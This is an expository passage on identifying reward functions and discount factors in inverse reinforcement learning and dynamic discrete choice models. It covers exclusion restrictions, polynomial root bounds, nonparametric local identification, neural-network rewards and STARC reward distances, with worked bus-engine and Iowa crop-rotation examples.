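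The example does not list the rewards, but we can calculate them from its data. In the first two states, the reward of action 1 relative to the reference action is 0.080 if γ is 0.336 and 0.280 if γ is 0.948. The agent with the larger γ gets more reward from action 1 but also gives more weight to its bad future consequences.

The two pairs therefore predict different behaviour when those consequences change. If both actions led to the same future, only the current rewards would affect the agent's choice, and by the same calculation it would choose action 1 in states 1 and 2 about 52 per cent of the time under the first pair and 57 per cent under the second.

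Averaging the two solutions gives a γ of 0.642 and a reward of 0.180 in both states. At that γ, the observed policy requires rewards of 0.157 in state 1 and 0.183 in state 2, so the average is not a solution. All the restrictions on the reward are linear in this example, and convexity fails only because the rewards that fit do not change linearly with γ.

The number of solutions depends on the data. Keeping everything else in the example fixed and changing only the probability of action 1 in state 2 gives:

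| Probability of action 1 in state 2 | Discount factors that fit |
|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.495 | 0.15 |
| 0.490 | 0.34 and 0.95 |
| 0.486 | 0.60 and 0.76 |
| 0.485 | none |

The agent's response to the difference between the two states gets stronger with each row. The lower solution rises, which matches the intuition that Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe, but the higher solution falls. At a probability just below 0.486, the two solutions merge and disappear, so the exclusion restriction or some other part of the model must be false. Abbring and Daljord include such a case, with a probability of 0.48. Finding a solution does not confirm the restriction, because a false restriction can also have solutions, and these will generally not be the true discount factor.

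An older assumption by Magnac and Thesmar leads to an equation that is linear in γ. They compare taking action a now and the reference action next period with taking the reference action in both periods, with optimal choices afterwards in either case. They assume that the difference in value between these two plans is the same in s₁ and s₂. The right side then reduces to γ times d·m, so at most one γ fits if d·m is not zero. In the three-state example, this γ is 0.31.

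Abbring and Daljord object that this assumption is hard to justify, because the difference between the plans already includes future consequences. They add that applied studies often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result as if it applied to equal current rewards. In one such study, Bayer and colleagues assume that a neighbourhood's past amenities help predict its future ones but do not affect the current benefit of living there. This restricts the reward itself, so several discount factors may remain possible.

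### Why the solutions are isolated

Abbring and Daljord prove in their first theorem that the solutions are isolated from one another if the left side of the equation is not zero or d·m is not zero.

The proof uses the power series for V. Moving everything to one side of the equation gives a function of γ that is a convergent power series between −1 and 1. Unless this function is zero everywhere, its zeros cannot accumulate at any point inside that interval. The two conditions ensure that it is not zero everywhere. At γ = 0 the right side of the equation is zero, so the function is nonzero there if the left side is nonzero. If the left side is zero, the function's slope at γ = 0 is d·m, which is nonzero by the second condition.

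Only finitely many solutions therefore lie between 0 and any fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. The theorem does not rule out infinitely many solutions approaching 1. This cannot happen when the number of states |S| is finite, because the sum of the power series is then a ratio of two polynomials. Multiplying by the denominator gives a polynomial equation of degree at most |S|, which has at most |S| roots unless the polynomial is zero everywhere.

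*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* lowers the maximum by one. It proves that γ = 1 is always a root of this polynomial. Since the model excludes γ = 1, at most |S| − 1 solutions remain. In the three-state example, the denominator is (1 − γ)(1 + 0.1γ)(1 − 0.9γ). Multiplying by it gives a cubic, and dividing out the factor 1 − γ leaves

0.1255γ² − 0.1611γ + 0.0400 = 0,

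whose roots are 0.336 and 0.948. With two states there can be at most one solution, so three is the smallest number of states that allows two. A model with a hundred mileage states could have up to 99, though the theorem does not imply that any realistic model comes close to this.

One can count the roots without solving the equation. The quadratic above is positive at γ = 0, negative at 0.64 and positive at 1, so it crosses zero twice in between. For polynomials of higher degree, Sturm's theorem gives the exact number of distinct roots in an interval. A computer can therefore determine whether a given policy and set of restrictions leave one discount factor, several or none. Rothenberg's test cannot do this because it is purely local.

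### Finite dependence

Some models have fewer solutions because the effects of a choice wear off. Suppose an agent takes either action a or the reference action now, then takes the reference action for the next ρ periods. If the resulting probability distribution over states is the same in both cases, the model has finite dependence of length ρ. The agent need not actually behave this way, because the condition concerns only the transitions.

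Abbring and Daljord prove in their second theorem that if this holds in both states of the exclusion restriction, there are at most ρ solutions. The coefficient of each further power of γ on the right side compares the probabilities of the states that the agent would reach after one more period of the reference action. Once those probabilities coincide, all later coefficients are zero, so the right side is a polynomial of degree at most ρ.

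In the bus problem, ρ is 1 because replacing the engine next month brings the mileage back to low, whatever the superintendent does this month. The implied maintenance costs are therefore linear in γ, and their difference is 2.20 − 0.80γ. If repair bills show that a high-mileage bus costs 1.50 more to maintain than a low-mileage one, γ must be about 0.87.

Equal maintenance costs would require a γ of about 2.7, so no permitted discount factor fits them. If each action cost the same at both mileages, mileage would not affect the superintendent's choices. With more mileage levels, equal costs at two of them need not contradict the data, but Abbring and Daljord consider the assumption questionable for Zurcher's buses. It would require that operating costs not rise over some range of mileage.

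Another example is a model of firms entering and leaving a market. Aguirregabiria and colleagues write that such a model has two-period dependence and therefore two possible discount factors. Abbring and Daljord find only one in a standard version where exit is free and demand does not depend on the firm's actions. If the firm stays out next period, it will be an outsider in the period after that, whether or not it is active now. The two paths therefore merge two periods after the first choice, but after only one period of the reference action. Since ρ is the number of periods of the reference action, the bound in this version is one.

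Finite dependence of length 1 leaves at most one solution, but a model without it can also have only one. Abbring and Daljord construct a model in which women choose whether to work and have one of three levels of experience. Working can raise experience and not working can lower it, and these effects never vanish. The current reward of work is the same at the two lower levels. The right side of the equation rises steadily with γ, so it equals the left side only at the true value of 0.80.

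A final period has a similar effect. If the reward of an action is the same at date t and a later date, the equation has at most T − t solutions, where T is the last period. The right side must again satisfy a condition that keeps the equation from holding for every γ. For example, suppose an observer sees choices in the last two periods and knows that the reward did not change. The observer can infer the reward from the last period, when there is no future to consider, and then infer γ from the change in behaviour one period earlier, which leaves at most one discount factor.

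### Fixing the reward without a reference action

The reward of the reference action, such as a firm's scrap value, is often unknown. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* replaces the assumption that this reward is known with any suitable set of linear restrictions on the reward function.

For a given γ, the policy leaves |S| free numbers in the reward. If the restrictions include |S| equations that determine those numbers, they fix the reward as a function of γ. Substituting that function into a further equation leaves γ as the only unknown, and clearing the denominator gives a polynomial of degree at most |S|. The further equation can be an exclusion restriction or another restriction from economic theory, such as that costs double when all input prices double, or that the cost of entering a market does not depend on its size. Any such equation allows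 at most |S| − 1 discount factors, provided that the polynomial is not zero for every γ.

The discount factor γ can be unique even when the reward is not. In a numerical model of entry and exit, the paper treats fixed costs, entry costs and scrap values as unknown, and assumes only that none of them depends on a variable that shifts profits. These assumptions do not determine the three unknowns, even if γ is known, but each of the resulting equations is linear in γ and gives its true value of 0.95. The solutions therefore pair one discount factor with a continuum of rewards. Proving that only finitely many discount factors fit therefore implies finitely many pairs only if the restrictions also fix the reward for each γ.

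The same approach applies to competing firms that each have their own discount factor. The paper simulates three firms with discount factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. It assumes that a firm's profit depends on how many rivals are active but not on which ones. This assumption, together with restrictions on entry costs and scrap values, leaves only the true discount factor for each firm.

### Common solutions of several equations

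When the observer has several extra equations, the true discount factor must solve all of them. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one exclusion restriction has solutions 0.17 and 0.90 and a second has solutions 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. Both polynomials therefore have the factor γ − 0.90. The common solutions are the roots of the polynomials' greatest common divisor, which a computer can find by repeated division.

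Abbring and Daljord conjecture that the true discount factor is almost always the only one that satisfies both of two exclusion restrictions. They warn against relying on this because they cannot describe the exceptions in economic terms, and the exceptions might include models that matter in practice.

Common solutions are also sensitive to sampling error. Abbring and Daljord change the choice probabilities in the last example by amounts too small to show at two decimal places. The first equation then has solutions 0.16 and 0.91, and the second has 0.25 and 0.68, so the equations no longer share a solution. The closest pair is 0.16 and 0.25, although the true discount factor is 0.90. A method that allows for sampling error returns two ranges, from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91. With enough data, the lower range would disappear.

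### Inequalities and the farmers of Iowa

Inequalities can eliminate some of the isolated solutions. In the three-state example, knowing that the reward of action 1 is below 0.2 in the first two states would rule out γ = 0.948. Inequalities without an extra equation usually leave a range of discount factors. Suppose the observer knows only that action 1 is worth at least as much in state 1 as in state 2. Then every γ up to 0.336 fits, as does every γ from 0.948 up to 1. If the inequality is reversed, every γ from 0.336 to 0.948 fits.

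*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* applies this to farmers in Story County, Iowa, who choose each year between corn and soybeans. Soybeans add nitrogen to the soil, which benefits the next crop, so planting corn two years in a row raises current income but lowers income the following year. The data are satellite records of 583,390 small plots from 2012 to 2023. The paper sorts the plots into three types, each with its own reward and discount factor. Its main result concerns the "partial rotators", about a third of the plots, where farmers plant corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time.

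The model has six states, formed by two possible previous crops and three levels of corn's profitability relative to soybeans. Soybeans are the reference action, with a reward of zero, so each discount factor γ determines the reward of corn. The only other restriction is that the reward of planting corn after corn must not fall when corn becomes more profitable. The discount factors that satisfy this restriction range from 0.681 to 0.848.

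Planting soybeans next year makes the soil equally good whatever the farmer plants now, so this model has finite dependence of length 1. The changes in the reward are therefore linear in γ. Calculating them from the rounded probabilities in the paper gives approximately

- 0.19 − 0.22γ when profitability goes from low to medium, and
- −0.06 + 0.085γ when it goes from medium to high.

Neither difference in reward may be negative, so γ must be between about 0.72 and 0.86. The paper's more exact bounds are 0.681 and 0.848. If the rewards at low and medium profitability had to be equal, γ could only be 0.848, and if those at medium and high profitability had to be equal, it could only be 0.681. The paper finds an interval because it assumes only that the reward does not fall as profitability rises.

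These bounds reflect how often farmers plant corn after corn. They do so somewhat more often at medium than at low profitability, while the future cost of doing so is smaller. If γ were very high, the smaller future cost would more than explain the increase, so the current reward would have to fall. From medium to high profitability, the frequency drops slightly, from 43.1 to 41.6 per cent, while the future cost rises. If γ were very low, the rise in future cost would have too little weight to explain the drop, so the current reward would again have to fall.

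The lower bound thus depends on a difference of 1.5 percentage points, which makes the estimate fragile. When the paper sorts the plots into types by two other methods, the ranges are 0 to 0.954 and 0 to 0.771. The paper uses only 16 yearly transitions to estimate how profitability changes, and it smooths these estimates. Without smoothing, the range is 0.459 to 0.629, which does not overlap with the main result. No discount factor satisfies the restriction for the type that almost always alternates crops, and the paper interprets this as a failure of the assumption for these farmers. The application shows how inequalities can bound a discount factor, but it is weak evidence about the patience of Iowa's farmers.

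### Rewards with a few unknown weights

Applied studies often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which already imposes strong linear restrictions. With six states and two actions, there are twelve rewards. If they depend on only three weights, they must satisfy nine linear equations. Six of these can fix the reward for a given γ, and the other three restrict γ.

In 2018, Komarova and colleagues studied such models without exclusion restrictions and, according to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, proved that the discount factor and the weights generically have a unique solution, meaning in all but exceptional cases. This conclusion is stronger than Abbring and Daljord's, but it requires the observer to know the features. With a separate weight for every state and action, the nine equations disappear and every discount factor fits again.

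Komarova and colleagues restrict the shape of the whole reward function, while Abbring and Daljord equate two of its values and leave the rest free. Many applied studies make both assumptions, which makes it hard to tell which one determines the estimate. Abbring and Daljord suggest first estimating γ from the exclusion restriction alone, so that an error in the assumed shape of the reward does not affect the estimate.

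### Several agents with unknown discount factors

When both discount factors are known, observing a second agent with the same reward often reveals that reward up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers agents who share a reward but have different and unknown discount factors. For example, physicians may agree on what is good for a patient but differ in how much weight they give to the following hours. In the paper's model, the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches.

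Their main identification result applies to one proposed list of discount factors at a time. For soft-optimal agents, each list gives a system of linear equations in the reward and the agents' value functions. If the equations are inconsistent, no reward fits. If they are consistent and their matrix has the highest possible rank, one reward fits up to a constant, but it may not be the true reward if the proposed discount factors are wrong. The result does not prove that only finitely many lists have a reward that fits.

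Yao and colleagues examine that question experimentally in three small environments, trying all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three agents, a reward fits only when all three discount factors are the true ones. With two agents in the simplest environment, every pair they try has a reward that fits, which suggests a continuum of such pairs. About 40 per cent of those rewards transfer poorly to new tasks. A third agent helps because each agent adds |S| × |A| equations but only |S| unknown values and one unknown discount factor.

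A grid search is good at detecting a continuum of solutions but can miss isolated ones. In Abbring and Daljord's three-state example, the solutions are 0.336 and 0.948, so an exact test in steps of 0.01 would reject every value it tried. If the true combination of discount factors lies on the grid and another isolated combination lies between grid points, the search finds only the true one. The experiments with three agents are therefore consistent with a unique solution but do not rule out a few others.

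If the agents maximise exactly, their choices give only inequalities, so the discount factors that fit those choices are less likely to be isolated values. For example, an agent that turns down a reward of 1 today for a reward of 2 tomorrow could have any discount factor of 0.5 or more. Yao and colleagues also propose a method for this case. It searches for a reward and discount factors that separate the agents' policies as clearly as possible. In the simplest environment it returned discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which ranked the three agents correctly but did not match their true values.

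## Reward functions that no finite list of parameters describes

With two mileage levels and two actions, the reward in the bus example consists of four numbers. If mileage can instead be any non-negative number, the cost of maintenance is a function of mileage, and no finite list of numbers describes every such function. Economists call a model with such an unknown nonparametric. Rothenberg's test covers only models with finitely many parameters, and its most natural extension to unknown functions does not hold.

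### Why the rank test needs finitely many parameters

Suppose that other solutions come arbitrarily close to the true parameter α₀. The possible directions from α₀ to these solutions form a circle when there are two parameters and a sphere when there are three. Any infinite sequence of points on a circle or sphere has a convergent subsequence, so some subsequence of the directions approaches a limit. A small step in that limiting direction has no first-order effect on the data, which makes the information matrix singular. A nonsingular matrix therefore rules out such a sequence of solutions.

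With infinitely many parameters, the directions need not approach a limit, even along a subsequence. For example, they don't if the first changes only parameter 1, the second only parameter 2, and so on, because any two of them are at right angles. Each direction can still have a first-order effect on the data, while the effects get weaker along the sequence.

For example, let the unknown be a sequence α = (α₁, α₂, …) whose squares have a finite sum, and let the square root of that sum be its length. Suppose the data imply one equation for each entry,

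αₖ(1/k − αₖ) = 0,

and the true value is the sequence of zeros. To first order, a small change h alters the k-th equation by hₖ/k. At least one of these effects is nonzero unless h is zero, so the derivative is one-to-one. With finitely many parameters, that would be enough for local identification.

But each equation has two roots, 0 and 1/k. The sequence with 1/k in position k and zeros elsewhere solves every equation, and its distance from the true value, zero, is 1/k. These solutions come arbitrarily close to zero as k grows, so zero is not locally identified. At each such solution, the first-order term is 1/k², and the squared term cancels it exactly.

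If only the first n entries are unknown, the test works. The derivative is then a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1/2, …, 1/n, which is nonsingular, so the test correctly shows that some neighbourhood of zero contains no other solution. All 2ⁿ solutions are isolated, but the nearest other solution to zero is 0.1 away when n is ten and 0.001 away when n is a thousand, so the radius of this neighbourhood shrinks to zero as n grows.

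The identified set of the infinite problem has no isolated points, but no continuous path within it joins two different solutions. Every solution has others arbitrarily close to it, because switching the kth entry between 0 and 1/k changes the solution very little when k is large. No path joins two solutions because an entry cannot move continuously from 0 to 1/k without taking values that violate its equation.

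### Conditions that restore local identification

Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014), in *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models*, give two ways to repair the test. Write the equations as m(α) = 0. Their first theorem requires that

- m is differentiable at α₀, in the sense that the error of the linear approximation becomes negligible relative to the distance from α₀;
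- the derivative is one-to-one;
- the derivative is onto, meaning that every possible change in the equations is the first-order effect of some change in α.

Under these conditions, α₀ is locally identified. The third condition guarantees that, for some positive number c, a step of length ε always has a first-order effect of at least cε. The sequence example violates this condition because changing each equation k by 1/k would require every hₖ to equal 1, and the squares of such a sequence have an infinite sum.

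Chen and colleagues consider this condition too strong for many economic models, including many whose equations contain averages of the unknown function. A function that alternates rapidly between 1 and −1 is large, but its averages over short intervals are close to zero, so it has almost no effect on the equations. Differentiability and a one-to-one derivative are not enough without a further condition, and their paper corrects a 2007 result by Chernozhukov, Imbens and Newey that relied on those two alone.

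The second theorem restricts which alternatives are compared with α₀. Suppose the error of the linear approximation is at most L times the pth power of the distance from α₀. Then α₀ is the only solution among the values of α whose first-order effect is larger than this bound. At any other solution the equations still hold, so the first-order effect and the approximation error must cancel, which is impossible if the first-order effect is larger.

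For a single unknown and a smooth equation, p is 2, and the curve cannot return to zero at any distance less than the slope divided by L. In the sequence example, L is 1 and the k-th slope is 1/k, so the k-th equation can return to zero at a distance of 1/k. These distances approach zero as k grows, so no positive distance is smaller than all of them.

A stronger condition for the example, but one that is easier to interpret, is that the sum of k²αₖ² is less than 1. Each nonzero entry of a solution adds 1 to this sum, so zero is the only solution that satisfies the condition. If the αₖ are the Fourier coefficients of the difference between two functions, a high k corresponds to rapid oscillation, so the condition requires the difference to be smooth. An economist can therefore restore local identification by excluding alternatives whose difference from the truth is jagged. The economist cannot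 justify this exclusion from the data, because the excluded alternatives fit the data equally well.

### Rewards on infinite state spaces

The convexity argument still holds because it uses no derivatives and does not depend on the number of parameters. When only the reward is unknown, the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy still form a flat set, and V can now be any bounded function of the state. Convex restrictions therefore cannot leave isolated alternatives, however many states there are.

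A reference action still leaves exactly one possible reward function, as long as that action's reward and the logarithm of its probability are bounded. An error of at most ε in the known part of the equation for V changes V by at most ε/(1 − γ).

Some other restrictions are less robust to estimation error. A state-only reward is identified if only constant functions have the same expected next value under all actions. On an infinite state space, this condition can hold even though some rapidly oscillating functions come arbitrarily close to violating it. The reward is then identified, but a tiny error in the estimated policy can lead to a large error in the reward.

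*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers bounded rewards, a finite horizon and almost any state and action spaces. It shows that the only undetectable changes to the reward are potential shaping and changes to events of probability zero. An undetectable change can still matter when an engineer uses the reward. Suppose a soft-optimal driver can choose any speed, and someone adds a reward of 1,000 for driving at exactly 50 km/h. The driver chooses exactly 50 with probability zero, so the distribution of journeys does not change. But a car that maximised the new reward exactly might drive at 50 all the time.

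The paper also proves that all soft-optimal policies in an environment give probability zero to the same events. The added freedom is therefore the same for every reward. It also forms a linear space, so the rewards that fit still form an affine space.

Even with an infinite state space, a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features has only d unknown weights, so an information matrix is available again. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this matrix is singular in the same directions at every weight vector. The information in a given direction is proportional to the average squared advantage that the corresponding change in reward creates, and this average is zero only for undetectable changes. If the matrix is nonsingular at one weight vector, no two weight vectors imply the same behaviour, so the local test also establishes global identification.

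### Discount factors with infinitely many states

When the discount factor is unknown, the convexity argument fails. An exclusion restriction allows at most |S| − 1 discount factors, where |S| is the number of states, so this bound sets no limit when there are infinitely many states.

Abbring and Daljord assume finitely many states, but their proof that the solutions are isolated needs only a convergent power series. With infinitely many states, the series still converges for every γ below 1 if the logarithm of the reference action's probability is bounded. Under the same conditions as before, there are then finitely many solutions below any fixed number less than 1, such as 0.99. Abbring and Daljord's bounds for finite dependence and for a finite horizon do not involve the number of states, so the same reasoning extends them to infinitely many states.

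Without finite dependence or a final period, infinitely many discount factors can fit. Suppose the reference action moves an agent from state x₀ to x₁, then to x₂ and so on forever, while an agent in state y stays there. In state s₁, action a leads to x₀ and the reference action leads to y. In state s₂, both lead to y. The agent takes action a equally often in s₁ and s₂, and the observer assumes that its reward is the same in both. With the reference action's reward set to zero, the equation for γ becomes

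0 = γ[V(x₀) − V(y)].

Now let the reference action have probability 0.5 in y and 0.5·exp(−0.1cₙ) in xₙ, where the cₙ are the coefficients of the power series

cos(log(1 − γ)) = 1 − γ²/2 − γ³/2 − ….

These probabilities all lie between 0.45 and 0.53. At temperature 1, V(x₀) − V(y) is the sum of 0.1cₙγⁿ, which equals 0.1·cos(log(1 − γ)). As γ approaches 1, the logarithm falls without limit, so the cosine crosses zero infinitely often. The discount factors that fit are 0, 0.792, 0.991, 0.9996 and so on, and each is isolated and has its own reward function.

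The states in this example could be points on a line, so a continuous state space does not prevent the problem. The example is contrived, because the agent's choices have to vary along the sequence in a very particular way. An observer who can rule out discount factors above 0.99 is left with two possible discount factors.

The discount factor γ may be locally identified even when the reward is not. Chen and colleagues give a condition for this in models that combine a few unknown numbers with an unknown function. In inverse reinforcement learning, a small increase in γ changes the action values at the rate E[V(s′)|s,a]. The condition is that no permitted changes to the reward and value functions can offset this effect, even approximately. If it holds, along with some continuity conditions, no solution close to the true one has a different γ. If the reward is unrestricted, an offsetting change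 always exists, which is why every discount factor fits.

Discounting may need more than one parameter. In Thaler's example, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. A common model of this present bias gives future periods weights of bγ, bγ², bγ³ and so on, where b is at most 1. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study agents who correctly foresee their own future bias. Two exclusion restrictions give two polynomial equations in b and γ, with finitely many solutions. The maximum number of solutions depends on the length of the horizon or, if the horizon is infinite, on the number of states. Data usually determine the product bγ much more precisely than either b or γ, because the two are nearly interchangeable in the equations.

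Researchers usually assume another function, the distribution of the agent's private payoffs. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that, for rewards with finitely many parameters, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data if the observer assumes almost nothing about this distribution.

### Rewards computed by neural networks

A neural network describes a reward function with a finite list of weights, but many lists can describe the same function. A small network might compute the reward of an input x as

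v₁·max(0, w₁x) + … + vₙ·max(0, wₙx).

Each term is a hidden unit, and max(0, ·) is called a ReLU. Reordering the units does not change the sum, so a network with ten different units has 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent orderings. Multiplying any wⱼ by a positive number and dividing vⱼ by the same number also leaves the reward unchanged, so the equivalent weight vectors form a continuum.

Rothenberg's test, applied to the weights, does not distinguish this ambiguity in the weights from ambiguity about the reward. For the agent that chooses the first of two actions 60 per cent of the time, a network with one hidden unit, input weight w and output weight v could compute the rewards from the input 1 for the first action and −1 for the second. If w is positive, the rewards are (vw, 0), and if w is negative, they are (0, −vw). In both cases the first reward exceeds the second by vw, so the weights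 fit the agent's choices whenever vw = 0.405.

The weights that fit lie on the two branches of a hyperbola. The rewards are (0.405, 0) on the branch where both weights are positive and (0, −0.405) on the branch where both are negative. The continuum of weights therefore produces only two rewards, both isolated. The information matrix for v and w has diagonal entries 0.24w² and 0.24v² and off-diagonal entries 0.24vw, so it is singular everywhere, even though both rewards are locally identified.

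These two rewards are the sparsest solutions found earlier, and they are isolated because one hidden unit cannot compute their average. With a second unit, the network can compute any pair of rewards, and the whole line (0.405 + c, c) fits. A finite set of solutions may therefore reflect only the researcher's choice of network size.

One can interpret a singular matrix by checking whether moving the parameters in a direction with no information changes the reward. Such a move never changes the reward in the network with one unit, but it can in the network with two. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the rewards are v₁ and v₂. Increasing v₁ and v₂ by the same amount changes the rewards but not the policy, so the reward itself is unidentified in this direction.

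The distinction applies to many other models, including mixtures. Plummer (2026), in *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models*, calls a function of the parameters identifiable if it has the same value at all parameters that imply the same distribution. In a simulated mixture of two normal distributions, Plummer tests which component has the larger mean. The test's two error rates add up to about 1 at every sample size, because swapping the component labels reverses the answer without changing the data. A test of one component against two well-separated ones becomes more reliable as the sample grows, even though the model's information matrix can be singular.

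### Which rewards count as nearby

When there are infinitely many states or actions, whether a solution is isolated can depend on how one measures distance. With finitely many states and actions, the usual distances differ by at most constant factors, so a reward that is isolated under one is isolated under all of them.

Chen and colleagues give an example whose solutions are all the sequences of 0s and 1s. Their distance gives each position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A solution with zeros in the first k positions and ones after them gets arbitrarily close to the zero sequence as k grows, because the total weight of the remaining positions shrinks to zero. If distance instead means the largest difference in any position, every other solution is at distance 1 from the zero sequence, so the zero sequence is isolated. Similarly, if a distance between rewards weights each state by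 how often the agent visits it, two rewards can be close even if they differ completely in rare emergencies.

Ordinary distances can also be misleading when there are only a few states. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far away but does not change which policies are better than others. A very small reward is close to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoids both problems. For a reward r(s,a), one version works as follows:

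1. Choose any fixed policy, such as picking actions at random, and compute its value function U under r. Replace the reward with r(s,a) − U(s) + γE[U(s′)|s,a]. Shaping r with a potential h adds h to U, and the two changes cancel.
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero, to remove the scale.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the results for the two rewards.

The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the two-action example, subtracting the average reward under random choice turns (0.405, 0) into (0.2025, −0.2025), and dividing by the length gives (0.707, −0.707). The reward (0, −0.405) gives the same result, so its distance from (0.405, 0) is zero. The reward (−0.405, 0), which fits if the agent is minimising reward, gives the opposite vector and is at distance 2, the maximum.

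This distance depends on the environment. If the agent gets a third action with zero reward, (0.405, 0) and (0, −0.405) are at distance 1, because the third action is as good as the second under (0.405, 0) but as good as the first under (0, −0.405). The distance also depends on γ, so to compare two candidate rewards with different discount factors, one has to choose the discount factor that will apply when the reward is used.

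Removing the scale is appropriate for exact maximisation, but it discards information about a soft-optimal agent. The rewards (0.405, 0) and (100, 0) are at distance zero, yet at temperature 1 an agent with the first reward would choose the first action 60 per cent of the time, while an agent with the second would choose it virtually every time.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their distance between rewards bounds the harm from using the wrong one. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that is at least as good under the wrong reward. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance, and for some such replacement it is at least another constant times the distance. Any other distance with both properties differs from theirs by at most constant factors. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random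 environments with 32 states, a version of their distance, STARC, had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier distances.

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, but one can still estimate the distance in a continuous environment by sampling. Skalse and colleagues did so for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The estimated distance from the original reward was 0.90 for a version that differed only by shaping, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order is right, but the first distance should have been zero. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which always increases the estimate. In this experiment, one could use the estimates to rank rewards by similarity but not to show that two were equivalent.

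## Is a policy the same kind of thing as reduced-form data?

Econometricians who study local identification start from a reduced form, which they can estimate without a theory of what produced the data, and ask how many structural parameter values would imply it. We can ask the same question about rewards only if the agent's policy can serve as the reduced form.

Rawat and Rust hold that a policy is the same kind of thing as reduced-form data. They call π(a|s) a "reduced-form model" that captures behaviour, and they describe structural econometrics as the attempt to invert it. They see the same division in machine learning, where behavioural cloning summarises what people do and inverse reinforcement learning is meant to explain it.

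### Estimating first and inverting afterwards

We can estimate Harold Zurcher's policy without a theory of how he made decisions. If high-mileage buses came into the shop 1,000 times and he replaced the engine 500 times, the estimated replacement probability is 0.5, whether he was minimising costs, following a manual or tossing a coin.

The policy contains all the information about the reward that the agent's choices provide. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, write the probability of a record of engine replacements, given the starting mileages, as a product of policy probabilities, one for each decision, and transition probabilities, one for each change in mileage. The reward affects this probability only through the policy, so two rewards with the same policy give every possible record the same probability.

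Economists call the step from the policy back to Q Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Hotz and Miller. With two actions, the agent takes the first when its advantage in Q is larger than the second action's advantage in private payoff. If F(x) is the probability that the second action's advantage in private payoff is at most x, then

π(first|s) = F(Q(s,first) − Q(s,second)).

F is strictly increasing, so we can run the formula backwards:

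Q(s,first) − Q(s,second) = F⁻¹(π(first|s)).

For Gumbel payoffs with σ = 1, F⁻¹(π) is the log ratio log[π/(1 − π)]. Abbring and Daljord use Gumbel payoffs but note that their results extend to any other known continuous distribution.

Norets and Tang carry the inversion through to the reward. When γ, F and the transitions are known, the policy determines

(I − γP₁)⁻¹r₁ − (I − γP₀)⁻¹r₀,

where r₁ and r₀ list the two actions' rewards in every state, and P₁ and P₀ are their transition matrices. This is the total discounted reward from taking the first action for ever, minus the total from taking the second for ever. In the miniature bus example with γ = 0.9, a high-mileage bus costs 3.55 a month to maintain and 5 to give a new engine. Maintaining for ever is then worth −35.5 and replacing for ever −50, a difference of 14.5. The log-policy reward gives −6.9 and −21.4, which is also a difference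 of 14.5.

The result is a linear system with one equation and two unknown rewards per state. It resembles the supply-and-demand system BΠ = −C, where the reduced form Π is also known and the structural parameters are underdetermined.

### Situations missing from the record

A regression fitted to data on families with modest incomes gives little evidence about millionaires. Demonstrations have similar gaps, but the agent's own choices determine what is missing. A superintendent who always replaces worn engines leaves no record of what happens to a worn engine that stays in the bus.

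Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, work out what an observer can learn from a fixed record when the expert maximises exactly. The earlier definition counted a reward as a solution only if it made the expert's action best in every state, including states the expert never enters. Lazzati and colleagues require only that no other policy earn a higher total reward from the starting states. They prove that the expert's action then needs to be best only in the states the expert reaches, so the observer does not need to know the policy elsewhere.

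The observer still needs to know where the untried actions would have led, and even an infinitely long record does not show this. Lazzati and colleagues therefore bound the true solution set between an inner and an outer set. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model consistent with the record, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. They prove that these are the tightest bounds an observer can learn, and that the two sets coincide if the record covers every state and action. A second record from someone who experiments more can bring the sets closer together.

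Their results are for a finite horizon, but the bus example shows the idea. Suppose again that the superintendent maximises exactly, maintaining at low mileage at a cost of 1 and replacing at high mileage at a cost of 5. If a worn engine would stay worn after another month of maintenance, maintaining it must cost at least 2.52, as before. If maintenance would instead return the bus to the low-mileage state, it would have the same effect as replacing the engine, so his choice to replace implies that maintenance at high mileage costs at least 5. That transition would be odd for a bus, but the record doesn't rule it out. His choices are therefore consistent with a high-mileage maintenance cost of 5 or more under any transitions, with a cost between 2.52 and 5 under some, and with a lower cost under none.

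These rewards would form a continuum even with known transitions, because the superintendent maximises exactly. A soft-optimal agent eventually takes every action in every state it can reach, so a large enough sample fills the gaps for those states. The equation for an unknown discount factor involves only states the agent can reach from the two states being compared, so isolated discount factors stay isolated. The rewards of unreachable states remain free, which adds a continuum, but they affect behaviour only if a new environment makes those states reachable.

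Sample size can still be a serious limit. Norets and Tang simulated 5,000 buses with 90 mileage levels and followed each until its first engine replacement. Few buses reached high mileage. The density of the estimated replacement probability peaks at over 500 at level 5 but only about 20 at level 80, so the estimate is roughly 25 times less precise at level 80.

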